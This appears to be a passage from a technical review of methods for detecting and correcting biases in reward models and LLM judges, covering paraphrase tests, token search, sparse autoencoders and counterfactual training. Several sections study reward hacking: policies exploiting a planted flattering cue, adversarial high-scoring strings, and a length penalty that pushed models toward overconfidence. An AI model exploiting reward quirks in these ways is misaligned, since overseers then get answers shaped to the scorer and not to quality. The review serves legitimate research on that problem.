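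Replacing an answer with an equally good one by another author changes more than a paraphrase does, including the examples, the order of the argument and the formatting. This source swap can therefore expose more biases, but it is harder to be sure that the two answers are equally good. Roytburg and colleagues had this difficulty with their control for self-preference, which swapped a judge's losing answer for another model's. Software engineers call checks like these metamorphic testing, and *SANE* (2026) automates them for LLM judges.

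### What rewording does to reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 such changes to RewardBench, a test set in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and counted how often ten leading reward models still gave the better answer the higher score. Most of the changes apply to both answers, so an edit that makes the writing slightly worse should not change their ranking. The table shows the accuracy of three of the models before and after seven of the changes.

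| Change | Skywork Reward 8B | Skywork Critic 70B | QRM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% | 71% → 74% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% | 75% → 65% |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% | 75% → 81% |
| Lookalike letters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% | 75% → 55% |
| Maths answers swap formats | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% | 55% → 53% |
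| "# bad" after each line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% | 70% → 91% |
| "# bad" in the better program, "# good" in the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% | 70% → 18% |

The last row has a known cause, because the comments don't affect what the programs do and labelling both programs "bad" did little harm. The maths result also has a known cause. In RewardBench's maths problems, the better answer always puts its result in a LaTeX box and the worse one always puts it under a heading, so a reward model can learn the format instead of the maths. The fall after paraphrasing has no such explanation. Something in the original wording was helping these models pick the better answer, but it could be almost any feature of that wording.

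Accuracy shows only the net shift, so it understates how many rankings changed. QRM's accuracy rose by about 21 points when both programs carried "bad" comments, so at least a fifth of its rankings must have changed. A tester who checked only for drops in accuracy would have passed the model. Wu and colleagues also found that some edits hardly changed the rankings but greatly changed the scores, which matters if a developer trains another model on those scores.

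An evaluator can fail a test without being biased. A Latin "e" and a Cyrillic one look the same to a person, but a language model receives them as different tokens. Skywork Reward's fall to 59%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, may only mean that it could no longer read the text.

Paraphrasing can also change an answer's quality. Llama 3 70B wrote these paraphrases, and if it made both answers equally clear, it may have removed a real advantage of the better answer. Wu and colleagues checked only a few by hand. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) put its paraphrased questions through a three-stage filter, and annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs for identical meaning, with 92% to 98% agreement. Errors at that rate would explain only part of a 16-point fall. But Wu and colleagues' paraphrases were not filtered this way, and a long answer contains more to distort than a question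 does.

LLM judges need an extra control because their verdicts vary even without an edit. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared each judge's agreement with itself when the request was reworded and when the same request was repeated. Across 25 judges and 880 items, rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with ordered ratings and by at most 0.057 on the others. *Jagged Judges* (2026) adds a string of 64 random characters to the judge's instructions to measure how far a meaningless change can move a verdict.

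A judge that gives every answer seven out of ten would pass all of these tests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore pairs paraphrases with edits that make an answer clearly violate the grading criteria. A reliable judge should change its verdict after these edits.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Another approach is to search for surprising scores and work out afterwards what they have in common. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 128,000 replies for each model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for each one built on Google's Gemma 2.

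Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and to "sonder", an obscure word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama gave its highest score to "freedom". Its lowest-scoring tokens included "homosexuals", though most were fragments of code.

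To see whether people shared these preferences, Christian and colleagues used data from a website where 12,515 visitors had compared thousands of Wikipedia topics. "Black people" ranked about 203rd in the visitors' comparisons and 6,591st on average among the reward models. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap. The researchers suspect that training data meant to discourage harmful answers contains these words mostly in rejected examples.

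Their evidence for a bias towards common words is weaker. Frequent words scored higher in all ten reward models when the question asked for the "best" thing, but positive words are also more common in English. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in only two of the ten. When the question asked for the "worst" thing, the same control raised the number of models with a significant effect from seven to eight. Scoring every token removes sampling error but not confounding, since words differ in many ways at once.

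Longer replies are too numerous to score them all. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token replies. Christian and colleagues instead started with a string of tokens and repeatedly swapped some of them, using the reward model's gradient (how its score responds to small changes) to choose promising swaps. One high-scoring reply to "What is the worst thing ever?" ends "This famous response WINS!" Few language models would write that, so this weakness, like the bias toward triple spaces, might never matter in training.

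### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggested that a reward model's values depend partly on the language model it started from, a hypothesis nobody had set out to test. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as "success" and "ability", and with *communion*, such as "family" and "friends". They scored these words on 54 versions of the question. For positive questions, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations.

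The same contrast appeared in the original language models, before any preference training. To find where two language models differ most, without choosing a value in advance, the researchers computed for each possible reply

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is the probability that Gemma gives the reply and q is the probability that Llama gives it. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.4, the result is 0.25 × 1.39 ≈ 0.35. The first factor keeps out junk. A reply with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion has a much larger log ratio, 6.9, but neither model would ever write it, and its result is practically zero. Between a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, "Freedom" had the highest value of all tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, after a formatting mark.

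In these comparisons, the developers' training choices could have caused the difference between the reward models, so the researchers trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset, which still didn't close the gap between Qwen and either Llama or Gemma. Since only the starting model differed, these results are good evidence that the starting model caused the gap. "The greatest thing ever" has no correct answer, so whether the gap is a bias depends on the criterion. A developer who wants scores to reflect only the preference data would count it as one.

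### Having the reward model guide the search

Testing a reward model on one-word replies shows little about how it handles ordinary answers. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) generate full answers that the reward model scores wrongly. They look for good answers that score below a known bad one, and bad answers that score above a known good one.

To find a good answer with a low score, they start with a language model trained to write good answers. At each step it lists its most probable next tokens, and the search picks the token that minimises

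r − α log π

where r is the reward for the answer so far, π is the token's probability and α sets how much fluency matters. (The printed formula adds the last term, which would favour improbable tokens if α were positive.) Suppose α is 1. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 2, its value is 2.69. If "No" has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 1, its value is 2.20, so the answer continues with "No". For bad answers with high scores, the search reverses the direction and uses a language model trained to write bad answers.

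On two safety datasets, this method found undeserved low scores more often than random edits or edits based on named attributes did, but it had no clear advantage at finding undeserved high scores. It relies on the good answers staying good, which is hard to ensure because, if the reward model is usually right, pushing an answer towards a low score will tend to make it worse. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check the answers, but an answer can remain harmless, for example, and still become less helpful than the one it is supposed to beat. The method also doesn't explain the failures it finds, so someone has to read them to work out what they share.

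### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to supply the candidate explanations. It rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, in the hope that each remaining entry, called a *feature*, corresponds to one recognisable concept. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, the steps are

z = TopK(W(x − b)) and x̂ = Dz + b

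Here x is the list of activations and z is the list of features, of which TopK keeps only the K largest. The matrix D turns the features back into x̂, an approximation of the activations. Training adjusts W, D and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible, and it needs no labels.

Keeping few features helps because training then tends to give a recurring combination of directions a feature of its own. Suppose that x is (3, 4), b is zero and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can reproduce x together, with strengths 3 and 4, but if K is 1, only the third can, with strength 5.

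Zhang and colleagues built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of its features, Σ wᵢzᵢ. A tester can therefore see how much each feature adds to a score, or change its weight and observe the result. The meaning of each feature is less certain, because the labels come from GPT-4o, which read texts that activated the feature. It labelled one feature that raises the reward "calculations and programming". The method requires a reward model built this way, so it doesn't directly reveal the biases of an existing one.

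The 2024 blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined an existing reward model with about 7 billion parameters. It estimated the effect of each of 32,000 features at several layers, then removed the most important ones to check these estimates. Removing a feature that responded to "I don't know" raised one answer's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. The reward model also gave higher rewards to answers that added "Thank you. No problem!" and lower rewards to answers with web addresses. A commenter found a likely source of the lower rewards in the training data, where 940 pairs had a web address only in the rejected answer and 199 had one only in the preferred answer.

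### From preference data to candidate biases

The same technique works on preference data, without access to any evaluator. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 32 features on these differences, with about four features active for each pair. GPT-5 described each feature, and another model checked the descriptions on new pairs. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

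Across seven datasets, these features captured on average about two-thirds of the predictive signal that a reward model could extract. Some findings were familiar, such as a 19-point advantage for markdown in votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One less familiar finding was that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning there by 31 points, often because voters preferred an unsafe answer.

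In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the prompts. The feature predicts the annotators' choices, but they may have rejected these answers for being irrelevant. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as in the political centre or on the left.

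A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability everywhere. To find out, a tester would add the topic to answers where it is relevant and have the reward model score them again.

Intervening on a feature can show that it affects the reward, but not that its label is accurate. In the 2024 post, removing features that responded to famous names and films changed the reward, but the author couldn't produce the expected effect by editing prompts. The author came to suspect that the features responded to items in a list. A tester also needs to edit the text and check that the edit changes both the feature's activation and the score.

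Movva and colleagues instead changed the data. They reversed the preferences in the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the dislike of refusals, then retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Those pairs therefore affected the model's behaviour, but the answers in them may also have differed in ways other than refusal.

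Correcting a bias with sparse autoencoders can still require naming it. *SteerRM* (2026) uses them to correct reward models and finds the features to suppress by comparing answers written in different formats.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | Biases it can reach | Main source of false alarms | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or source swap | Verdicts | Any that the change disturbs | The change alters quality | A rate of changed verdicts |
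| Exhaustive token search | Scores for chosen replies | Those visible in one token | Words that are odd replies for other reasons | A readable ranking |
| Reward-guided search | Scores for partial answers, and a language model's token probabilities | Those visible in answers that model is likely to write | The answer really does get better or worse | Examples without a cause |
| Sparse autoencoder on activations | The evaluator's internal states | Those that the learned features represent | Wrong labels | Short descriptions |
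| Sparse autoencoder on preference data | Pairs and verdicts | Those that vary within the pairs and show up in embeddings | Confounding | Short descriptions |

If an evaluator only chooses between A and B, the only methods that work are changing the answers and using preference data. The language-model proposers that Wang and colleagues used also need scores, though a version could use pairwise choices instead. These proposers name a candidate bias directly, which a rate of changed verdicts can't do. A tester could therefore paraphrase the answers first to learn whether something is wrong, then give a proposer the answers whose scores moved most.

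### Biases that every edit leaves alone

An evaluator can pass every paraphrase test and still be badly biased. Suppose it gives 8 to an essay praising freedom and 7 to an equally good essay praising love, and gives every paraphrase the same score as its original. The tests miss the bias because a paraphrase of an essay praising freedom still praises freedom. In the earlier formula, g differs between the two essays but is the same for all versions of either one, so g(x′) − g(x) is always zero. Adding more edits of this kind, such as typos, quotation marks or translation into Spanish and back, wouldn't reveal the bias either.

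A tester could reveal the bias by editing one essay into the other, but would need to know which value to replace. A source swap might reveal it by accident if the other author preferred love. Someone would then have to judge whether the two essays were equally good, which is harder than checking that a paraphrase kept its meaning.

Source swaps also miss biases for or against any trait that all the sources share. If every available model writes cautious answers, swapping one model's answer for another's can't reveal a bias towards caution. Movva and colleagues point out that preference data has the same limit. If both answers in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the choices can't reveal a preference between the two. In the PRISM dataset, which sampled answers from 21 language models, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond.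 Answers in Community Alignment, which asked one model for four answers with diverse values, differed more in content. The way a tester generates answers therefore limits which biases the audit can find, even if nobody chooses an attribute to test.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns on the part of RewardBench 2 about following precise instructions, and none passed. They couldn't tell whether the data contained no superficial patterns or only ones their short programs couldn't express.

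## Does training on counterfactual pairs remove a bias or move it?

A developer who finds a bias in a reward model can train it away with counterfactual data augmentation. This method uses edited answers to make counterfactual pairs and adds them to the training data so that the model stops using the attribute behind the bias. The retrained model may pass the test that exposed the bias but have a new bias, or cause one in the models it trains.

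### One training pair

The recipe in Bharadwaj and colleagues starts with a pair in which neither answer has the attribute. GPT-4o adds the attribute to the rejected answer, and the new pair tells the reward model that the preferred answer should still win. In this invented example, a user has asked how to keep bread fresh:

| Answer | Text | Score before training |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Keep it in a bread bin and freeze what you won't eat within three days. | 1.0 |
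| Rejected | Keep it in the fridge. | 0.2 |
| Rejected, with jargon | Refrigeration is the optimal storage modality for crumb integrity. | 1.6 |

Before training, the reward model gives the preferred answer a 69% chance of beating the plain version of the bad advice, but only a 35% chance of beating the jargon version. Training on the new pair raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the jargon version's.

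The two answers in the new pair differ in both advice and jargon, so the reward model can rank them correctly by scoring good advice higher or by penalising jargon. The rejected answer contains the jargon in every added pair, so a flat penalty on jargon is easy to learn. If the original data favoured jargon, a small penalty would cancel that bias, but too many added pairs would bias the model against jargon. To train the model to ignore jargon, a developer could instead add jargon to both answers, or label the plain and jargon versions of the same answer as a tie.

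### Edits that change the right answer

Lu and colleagues (2018) used an early version of the method against gender bias. They swapped gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and trained on the altered sentences together with the originals. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained text classifiers on quality-changing edits. They paid people to reverse the verdict of film reviews while changing as little as possible. One editor turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. A small neural network trained only on original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of the original reviews it had not seen, but only 55.7% of revised ones. After training on both kinds, it correctly classified 81.7% of the originals and 92.0% of the revised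 reviews.

This works because everything the editors leave unchanged stops predicting the verdict. If most reviews of horror films are negative, a classifier can learn to treat the word "horror" as a sign of a negative review. Once each review also has a version with the opposite verdict, the word no longer helps. The editors don't need to know that genre was a problem, so such edits can weaken a bias that nobody has named.

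Counterfactual pairs can also teach a model to ignore things that matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a picture caption about two children eating pizza. If editors always make a statement about the caption false by changing "eating" to "drinking", a model may learn to check only the verb and miss a change from "two children" to "three". Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that editing too few of the relevant features can be worse than adding no edited data.

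They found the same problem in a real model, RoBERTa. When trained on pairs in which editors had only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new insertions but 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation. When trained on the same amount of ordinary data, it scored 74.9% and 69.3%. Training on a wider variety of edits improved accuracy on a separate dataset. These models are old and small, but a reward model could likewise learn to ignore clarity if its training pairs varied only in factual accuracy.

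### Five biases before and after training

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They tested three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four reward models trained on the same preference data. For each attribute, they measured how often an evaluator preferred the version that had more of it, and how often its choice differed from that of most human annotators.

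The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did. The LLM judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people were split about evenly. Across all five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

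Some of that disagreement is noise in the human votes. The agreement score counts a unanimous vote by the three annotators as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 67%. For length it was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, about as many as random voting would produce. On a typical length pair, the human majority may depend on who happened to vote, and even a perfect evaluator would often disagree with it. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the three annotators there were the researchers themselves.

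The reward models could have learned to prefer two of the attributes, structure and jargon, from their training data. When only one of two answers was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The reward models were more biased than the annotators. On the edited pairs, the five attributes had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

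Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 new pairs per attribute. The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Attribute | How often the reward models prefer the version with it | How often they disagree with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
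| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The training clearly brought the reward models closer to people on vagueness and jargon. On lists and flattery it may have moved them further away, and Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. The reward models had liked lists about as much as people did and flattery somewhat less, so there was no excess to remove. (The intervals treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although both come from the same pairs, so they are probably wider than necessary.)

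Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so the training didn't damage the reward models' general ability to pick good answers. It could still have introduced a narrower bias. In each new pair, GPT-4o had rewritten only the losing answer, so a reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's phrasing. The tests wouldn't detect this, because double rewriting had put both versions of each test answer through GPT-4o. Bharadwaj and colleagues could have avoided the problem by having GPT-4o paraphrase the winning answers too.

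Training against one attribute might also change how a reward model responds to another. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained models on the combined pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, and the models improved on all three. The models preferred jargon about 23% of the time, close to the human 20.9%, and longer answers 45.2% of the time, still well above the human rate. But the researchers tested only the attributes they had trained against.

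### Crome's unlisted attributes

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduces Crome, a method meant to protect a reward model from irrelevant attributes without listing them. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists the attributes that *should* matter for a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then makes a poor answer better or a good answer worse on one of these attributes, and the reward model should score the better version higher. These are quality-changing edits, like the edits to film reviews in Kaushik and colleagues' study.

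Crome also uses neutral pairs, which attach two answers to an unrelated question and label them a tie. If the question is how to boil an egg, then a long answer about exercise and a short one are equally useless, so any gap in their scores must come from something irrelevant. For a gap of Δ, the loss on a neutral pair is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A gap of two points raises it to 1.13. (The printed loss has the opposite sign, which would encourage a gap.)

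The claim to resist unlisted biases depends on the assumption that only the listed attributes determine an answer's true quality. If Gemini leaves an important attribute off the list, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect, the edits never vary it, and the reward model may learn to ignore it, as in Joshi and He's experiments.

The neutral pairs have a different weakness, because a reward model could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off-topic. It would then score any two irrelevant answers as tied but still favour the longer of two relevant ones. The edits to relevant attributes might even encourage this, since adding facts to an answer usually makes it longer. Crome's theoretical guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that relevant attributes don't affect irrelevant ones, and an answer's completeness partly determines its length.

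The experiments offer some support for Crome. A reward model built on Gemma 2 9B scored 87.8% on RewardBench with Crome, 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers written for other prompts. Crome did better on 21 of 23 meaning-preserving changes from reWordBench, such as paraphrases and added code comments, although it had not been trained on them. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% of its original value when the answers changed, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome was more accurate than RRM on both the original and the altered answers, but only slightly more stable.

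Some of Crome's extra accuracy may come from Gemini's knowledge of facts and safety, since the gains over RRM were largest on safety and reasoning questions. Crome did worse than RRM on the hard chat questions in three of six comparisons. When a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the edits, Crome still beat RRM on both benchmarks, but by smaller margins.

Another version used ties that kept the original question. A language model rewrote the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style. This version did best on reWordBench, as one would expect if ties between irrelevant answers don't fully carry over to relevant ones. The researchers say they don't know how well Crome would handle a completely new irrelevant attribute. They could find out by planting an unusual cue in the preference data and checking whether Crome's reward model learns it.

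### Penalising dependence without edits

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, planted a cue of this kind, though they told their method what to look for. Their *causal reward model* uses no edited pairs. The developer chooses an attribute Z, sorts the training answers into bins by Z and adds a penalty when the rewards in different bins have different distributions:

loss = preference loss + λ Σ MMD(Pₘ, Pₘ′)

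Here Pₘ is the distribution of rewards in bin m, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between distributions and is zero when they are identical. A "conditional" version compares the distributions separately for preferred and rejected answers, so that a real difference in quality between the bins does less harm.

The penalty encourages independence, but Fawkes and Evans showed that independence doesn't guarantee counterfactual invariance. The penalty also requires someone to name Z, and so does removing a direction from a judge's activations.

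For the planted cue, the researchers wrote "Yes, you are right." at the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They trained reward models on this data, used them to train chatbots, and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of the questions. The basic penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%. These reductions are large, but the measure is lenient, because a chatbot that used the phrase in 49 of its 50 answers to every question would score 0%.

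In another experiment, they tried to remove an artificial link between a topic and positive sentiment in reviews. On Yelp reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias and raised accuracy to about 98%. On film reviews that mentioned music, it reduced the measured bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. A classifier that guessed at random would get 50% right and also have a bias close to zero, so much of the drop in bias may come from the classifier getting worse at the task. The basic penalty left more bias (9.5) but raised accuracy to 88.4%.

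### Shorter answers and more confidence

The most direct evidence that a repair can cause a new problem comes from a length penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward was

R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

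where R is the score from a Skywork reward model and λ was 0, 4 or 8. They trained four models at each setting. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the results changed as follows:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

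Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, and any change in flattery wasn't statistically significant. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that pressure to exploit the reward moved from length to confidence, which they call *reward bias substitution*. A simpler possible explanation for the large drop in accuracy is that a model that has learned to be brief may leave out the reasoning or alternatives that would have led it to the right answer. Instructing an otherwise identical model to write equally short answers would help separate the effect of brevity from that of the changed reward.

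The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, cutting 34 tokens raises the score by 2.7 points, more than twice the increase that triple spaces or a fake quotation produced in a Skywork reward model of the same size and generation. Lamparth and colleagues chose the values of λ without first measuring how much the reward model favoured length, so the penalty may have replaced a mild preference for long answers with a severe one for short answers. The experiment shows that fixing one attribute can damage others, but not that a well-measured correction or training on counterfactual pairs would do so.

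### What audit scores can't distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues sort repairs by whether training a model with the repaired reward changes the true quality of its answers, and whether it shifts the average level of any other irrelevant attribute.

| True quality | No other irrelevant attribute shifts | Another irrelevant attribute shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
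| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A further class covers repairs whose outcome depends on which answers the developer used to design them. A shift in another bias counts in either direction, so a length repair that also made a model less flattering would be a "contaminated" success.

They then prove that no score computed on a fixed audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, four starting models are trained on the same repaired reward and end up in different classes. The audit results are identical because the audit answers and the reward model are the same in all four cases.

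A simplified version shows how this happens. Training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. Suppose the original reward was quality plus w times length, and the repair removes the length term completely. If the attributes of the starting model's answers follow a joint bell curve, the repair changes the trained model's average level of attribute j by

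−w × Cov(length, j) / β

where Cov is the covariance between length and attribute j in the starting model's answers. With w and β both equal to 1, and invented covariances, the four cases are:

| In the starting model, longer answers tend to be | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, and equally confident | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| Worse and less confident | +0.3 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
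| Better and less confident | −0.3 | +0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| Better, and equally confident | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The repaired reward model in this example has no bias, so it would pass a perfect counterfactual test for length and confidence. Confidence still rises in two cases, because the old bonus for length had encouraged long, hedged answers. A counterfactual test can therefore correctly measure an evaluator's bias without showing how training on that evaluator will change a model. More edited pairs wouldn't help, since the result depends on the starting model's tendencies.

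The theorem shows that an audit can mislead but doesn't establish how often this happens. Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' regression correction, which nearly eliminated the overall correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval. When they used corrected reward models to pick the best of several answers, the length-adjusted win rate fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on school maths problems fell by 3.6 points in one case.

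They also looked for correlated attributes in 14,375 answers by eight models. The answers were to people who had described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a preference for short answers might encourage flattery. But the length penalty in their experiment had no clear effect on flattery, which suggests that such a correlation isn't enough to predict what training will do.

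### Thirty repairs and a proposed remedy

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference learning. Five had lowered true quality in at least one setting, including two in the reviewers' own tests. One of those two methods came from an overlapping group of researchers, and it still improved results for four of five reward models. Another 12 had improved the trained model's answers, but the studies hadn't reported whether other irrelevant attributes shifted. Studies of the remaining 13 hadn't measured the effect on a trained model's quality. No study of the 30 methods had measured confidence in a trained model's answers. Some of these methods may well reduce bias without causing other problems, but the published evidence can't establish that.

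Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the answers that result from using the reward model. The developer trains one model on the original reward and one on the repaired reward or, more simply, uses each reward to select the best of several answers, then compares the quality of the two sets of answers and, at a minimum, their length, confidence and flattery. They also recommend repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models and reporting any change in the scale of the rewards, because larger rewards push a model further from its starting point even if every ranking stays the same.

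They prove that these measurements are enough to identify the correct class, but this is nearly true by definition, since the classes consist of changes in quality and in the tracked attributes. The proof also assumes that the developer can measure true quality, which is possible for trivia and maths. For essays or advice, the developer would need people or another evaluator, whose own biases could hide the problem. Averages can also miss a shift. If a model became more confident when wrong and less confident when right, its average confidence might not change.

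The remedy doesn't cover attributes that no one measures. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a passed test shows only "no substitution within the measured panel". If correcting a length bias led a model to invent more quotations from officials, a test of length, confidence and flattery would not detect the change unless the measured quality also fell.

A developer could search more widely by giving the two trained models' answers to a language-model proposer, or to a sparse autoencoder like the one Movva and colleagues used on preference data, and looking for any systematic difference. No one would have to name the attribute first, and every difference found would be one that training had produced. The search would still miss differences that the proposer or autoencoder couldn't represent, and any bias that both models had learned equally.

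## Does an evaluator that ignores style measure the right thing?

A judge that passes every answer has no length bias, formatting bias or self-preference, because no edit changes its verdict. It is also useless, since it can't tell good answers from bad ones. A developer who has trained a bias out of an evaluator therefore also needs to check that it still responds to quality.

### Two scores instead of one

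Chen and colleagues, who drew the distinction between quality-preserving and quality-changing edits, measure a judge's response to each kind separately:

S = share of quality-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged

R = share of quality-changing edits that change the verdict

The judge that passes everything has S = 1 and R = 0. A judge that reverses its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Every combination in between is also possible, because the two shares come from different sets of edits. For example, a judge that ignores bold type may or may not change its verdict when a number is false.

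Averaging S and R hides this. A judge with S = 0.98 and R = 0.30 averages 0.64, and so does a judge with S = 0.70 and R = 0.58. The first rarely changes its verdict, while the second changes 30% of its verdicts for no good reason. If a tester cares more about invariance and gives S 80% of the weight, the judge that passes everything scores 0.80, while a judge with S = 0.85 and R = 0.55 scores only 0.79.

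Composite scores already in use have similar problems. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) combines accuracy, consistency and two bias penalties into one reliability score. A small Qwen judge scored 0.714 in Hindi and 0.700 in English, although it preferred padded answers 25% of the time in Hindi and 7.5% in English. The length penalty only starts at 50%, so this difference did not affect the scores.

### Widening a claim and strengthening it

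Chen and colleagues measured S and R on one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They distinguish two ways of overclaiming. A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, and a strength edit makes it more certain or more emphatic about the same cases. For example:

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | The supplement may improve sleep in nurses who work nights. |
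| Wider scope | The supplement may improve sleep in people who work nights. |
| Greater strength | The supplement improves sleep in nurses who work nights. |

One model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that the facts hadn't changed. Three people then read each pair, without knowing which sentence was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence allowed. A majority of them confirmed 246 of the 288 quality-changing edits. The human check matters because a model that can't detect a difference would discard the same edits that judges miss. In an earlier version of the pipeline, the checking model rejected all 12 strength edits it checked.

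Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues converted the grades into verdicts using a separate cut-off for each judge. They chose cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or above, because a judge can always gain sensitivity by giving up invariance.

| Judge | S | R | R for scope | R for strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
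| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
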